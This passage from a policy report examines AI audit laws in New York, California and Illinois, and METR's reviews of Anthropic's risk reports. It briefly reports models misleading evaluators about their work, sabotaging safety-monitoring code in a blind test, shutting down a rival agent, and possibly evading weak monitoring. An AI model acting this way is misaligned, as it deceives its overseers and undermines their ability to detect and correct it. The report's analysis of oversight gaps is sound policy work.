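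Critics such as Casper and colleagues fear that weak audits create undeserved trust, and Gerchick and colleagues found claims in New York that could have this effect. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that "our candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't include the number of applicants in each group. An auditor labelled tools as having "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Early news reports described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of bias. A job seeker who believed this might be less likely to question a rejection.

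Defenders of the law can answer that outsiders know about these weaknesses only because it made employers publish their audits. Before 2023, nobody could have collected 116 of them and discovered that some used random scores. The law has also created paid work for auditors, who might develop better methods with experience. These benefits would grow if the city adopted some of the researchers' recommendations, such as keeping all audits in one public archive and stopping employers from overwriting old ones.

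The defenders also argue that audits give people grounds to sue. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and changes nothing gives plaintiffs evidence against it. But this also gives employers a reason not to publish. Fines for using one unaudited tool every day for a year would total at most about $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to keep a bad audit private and risk the fine. Legal protection for companies that publish bad results and promptly fix the cause might make companies more willing to publish, but it would weaken some candidates' claims.

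Liability could instead fall on the auditor. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they haven't taken reasonable care. A court could easily find an auditor liable for testing random numbers, but it would be harder to blame one who calculated every impact ratio correctly and missed the CV template, because no settled auditing practice would have required checking for it.

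## Audits of the largest AI developers

Unlike New York City's law, which covers hiring software, newer state laws cover the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require these companies to hire an outside auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet, but the statute already determines much of what the auditors will examine. A review by the evaluation group METR addressed a harder question than the Illinois audits will, and it gives some idea of what they may miss.

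### Rules that companies write for themselves

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Most of the bill's duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including recognising dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and managing risks from using its own models internally. The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or name any tests, so the company chooses both. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

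The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition would exclude a chatbot that misread thousands of X-rays because of a scanner's marker, however many patients it harmed, but might include a model's hidden tendency to disable its developer's safety systems.

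Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, but this excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A company whose own tests reveal a dangerous flaw in a model would therefore usually have no incident to report, although its summary of the test results should mention the flaw if it releases the model.

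New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. The New York deadlines in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Published framework | Incident reports | Outside audit |
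|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2028 | Within 72 hours | Every year from January 2028 |

California and New York rely on what developers disclose about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift towards independent verification. The statute's wording determines what the auditor verifies.

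### What the Illinois auditor checks

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the company to publish a framework, follow it, review it yearly, publish its reports on new models and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

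This is a process audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Nothing in the section requires anyone to test the model. An auditor could argue that checking the company's statements about risk sometimes requires running the model. But the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that honestly overlooked a flaw would probably still comply.

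The required audit does not cover flaws that a company's framework never mentions, so an auditor would find one only by luck or by going further than the law demands. Suppose a framework commits the company to testing whether each new model tries to escape oversight. The company runs the test, the model passes, and the company reports the result accurately. But the model also weakens safety-monitoring code when asked to repair a crash, as one of the saboteurs in Anthropic's blind test did, and nobody has noticed. The auditor could still truthfully report full compliance.

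A process audit can still catch serious failings. An auditor with the company's records could discover that staff skipped a promised test, tested a different version from the one they released, or left a bad result out of the published summary. Any of these failings could let a dangerous model reach the public, and detecting them requires no new science.

The company also writes the document that the auditor judges it against. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi on Anthropic's record, recounts a dispute over one such document. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for supplementing its existing safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both descriptions could be accurate, but an auditor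 can find few breaches of a framework that contains few firm commitments.

### Access, independence and publication

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. This clearly covers documents and probably internal test results, which would give the auditor part of what earlier sections called outside-the-box access. The law doesn't mention the model's parameters, its training data or a right to query the model. An auditor who wanted any of these would have to persuade the company that they were reasonably necessary for a compliance audit.

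Illinois lets the company restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, but it doesn't guarantee the auditor access to the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggested similar safeguards as a way to give auditors that access without leaks.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that led to many false readings in Gujarat.

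The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The law also lets the company redact the copies it gives to the state, so officials might not see the full findings either.

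The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce these penalties (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and a published report of non-compliance might worry the company more than the fine.

### California's rules for auditors

California took the opposite approach in September 2026 by regulating auditors without requiring any audits. The enacted text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit".

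The law defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. As in Illinois, the definition focuses on the organisation around the model, so an auditor may test the model too, but an audit can qualify without such testing.

AB 1405 sets stricter requirements for the report's contents. The auditor must state the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within scope that wasn't assessed and any material gaps in access. If the X-ray company refused to provide its training images, the auditor would have to record that, so readers could tell whether the auditor had found no problems in the images or hadn't examined them.

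The company itself might be the only reader of the audit report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Illinois requires publication, and the report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of what the auditor couldn't check.

The independence rules are stricter than New York City's. Auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and a firm can't assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had material responsibility for the audited matter in the previous 12 months. To register, applicants describe the standards they use and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate or reliable, but registration doesn't test their skill. The state publishes this information with a notice that it doesn't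 endorse the applicants. Licensed accountants can satisfy the report and independence rules by following their profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects.

The companion law, SB 813, comes closer to the model. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so the state could favour applicants with evidence that their methods find hidden flaws.

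SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, says it establishes independent evaluations to help keep AI safe, but calls the framework voluntary. The first version would have given companies a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The change makes certification less attractive to developers, but it also prevents a weak certificate from shielding them when an undetected flaw hurts someone.

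Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September 2026 on faster deadlines and on-site verifiers. On-site verifiers could see more than an auditor who reads a company's documents once a year, if they had access to its models and the staff who train them.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments to judge whether their conclusions were justified. For a March 2026 review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined unpublished evidence from the company with its own measurements of the model's ability to complete software tasks. It agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that another assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion.

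The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report in August. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of what its models had done in extreme, staged tests. Claude Mythos 5 had sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work. It had also shut down a rival when several AI agents competed in a shared workspace.

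METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

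These judgments are consistent because a developer can argue in several ways that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards may stop it if it tries, or training may have given it good aims. METR relied mainly on the first argument. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is little threat for now, even if its aims are bad and its safeguards are weak.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be made again for each more capable model, and the next one may arrive soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a later METR study, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If models become able to cause a catastrophe, the case for safety will have to rest on the safeguards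 and training that METR found less convincing. A risk rating of "low" from the same methods would then be weak evidence of safety.

METR also saw examples, left out of the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring for model misbehaviour, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might help someone evade the monitoring, but readers then have to take the reviewer's word for what they mean. The same problem affected METR's later study of the pace of research at Anthropic, where the company redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

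An Illinois auditor could find no fault with the same company. If Anthropic's framework promised a risk assessment, and the company carried it out and published a summary, it would have complied even if the assessment couldn't rule out the danger. To reach METR's conclusion, an auditor must ask how likely the company's tests were to find a problem. Illinois law allows auditors to ask this but doesn't require it for their report.

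### Levels of assurance

One response to this gap is to grade audits by how much confidence they can support. Accountants already do something similar. After a full examination, they give an opinion that a company's statement is correct, but after a lighter review, they say only that they found no reason to change it. An earlier draft of SB 813 had grades for the AI system itself. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft included a minimum standard for complying with state law and a designated group of auditors who could judge whether a system substantially exceeded it. The enacted law contains neither the minimum standard nor the higher one.

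AVERI, a research institute founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a scale for auditing whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels":

1. A time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to the better outside evaluations that companies commission today. The auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, so it can conclude only that the claims hold up if that information is honest and reasonably complete.
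2. A deeper audit with more non-public information about the company and its systems. The auditor can check more of the important claims directly and depends less on the company's word.
3. A more intensive version, which leaves much less room for a company to mislead the auditor and so supports a firmer conclusion.
4. Continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. A government could rely on its conclusions when checking compliance with an international treaty.

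Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors don't yet have the methods for the highest levels.

The scale would make the Illinois reports easier to interpret, because two audits can both find "substantial compliance" after very different amounts of checking. But its levels mostly measure how much the auditor has to trust the company. The company behind the marker model reported its 90% score honestly, and an auditor could have verified every record of it without learning about the marker. More access makes an auditor more likely to discover such a flaw, provided the auditor also has a method for finding flaws that the company doesn't know about.

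A separate rating could cover how well an auditor can find hidden behaviours. For example, an auditor might state that its tools had found 70 of 100 planted behaviours in similar models, with a given number of false alarms. This result wouldn't apply exactly to accidental flaws, but readers would learn more from it than from a list of the documents the auditor had read.

### Requiring audits before the methods exist

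Supporters of the new laws expect the audit requirement to create a profession of AI auditors. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as a durable framework for accountability. Citizen Portal, which covers legislative hearings, reports that the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses depend on. He argued that registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence in AI.

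A yearly audit requirement would give audit firms steady income and a reason to train specialists. Auditors would also learn how several companies run their tests, which outsiders rarely see. SB 813 requires California to review its criteria regularly as technology and good practice change, so the state could add better methods to the rules without a new statute. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

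The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative told legislators that AI auditing lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to uneven audits and create distrust. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that some standards are missing, as the Chamber argued.

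The comparison with accounting is also imperfect, because an accountant can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company holds, but no outside record lists a model's hidden behaviours. Auditing agents still miss many behaviours planted by researchers, and METR, one of the most experienced groups in the field, doubted that the methods it reviewed would reveal a higher risk.

This objection applies fully to a promise that a model has no dangerous flaws, but it is much weaker against the Illinois audit, because checking whether a company ran its promised tests and reported them honestly is ordinary audit work. Illinois can reasonably require those checks in 2028 without waiting for better ways to search a model for flaws. The danger is that companies will advertise the result as proof that their models are safe, as some vendors did with New York's bias audits.

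Illinois could reduce that danger by adopting California's rule on limitations and requiring companies to publish the auditor's list of what it didn't check. California, which has the power to designate verifiers, could require them to provide results on planted flaws. Auditors already have the methods needed for both changes.
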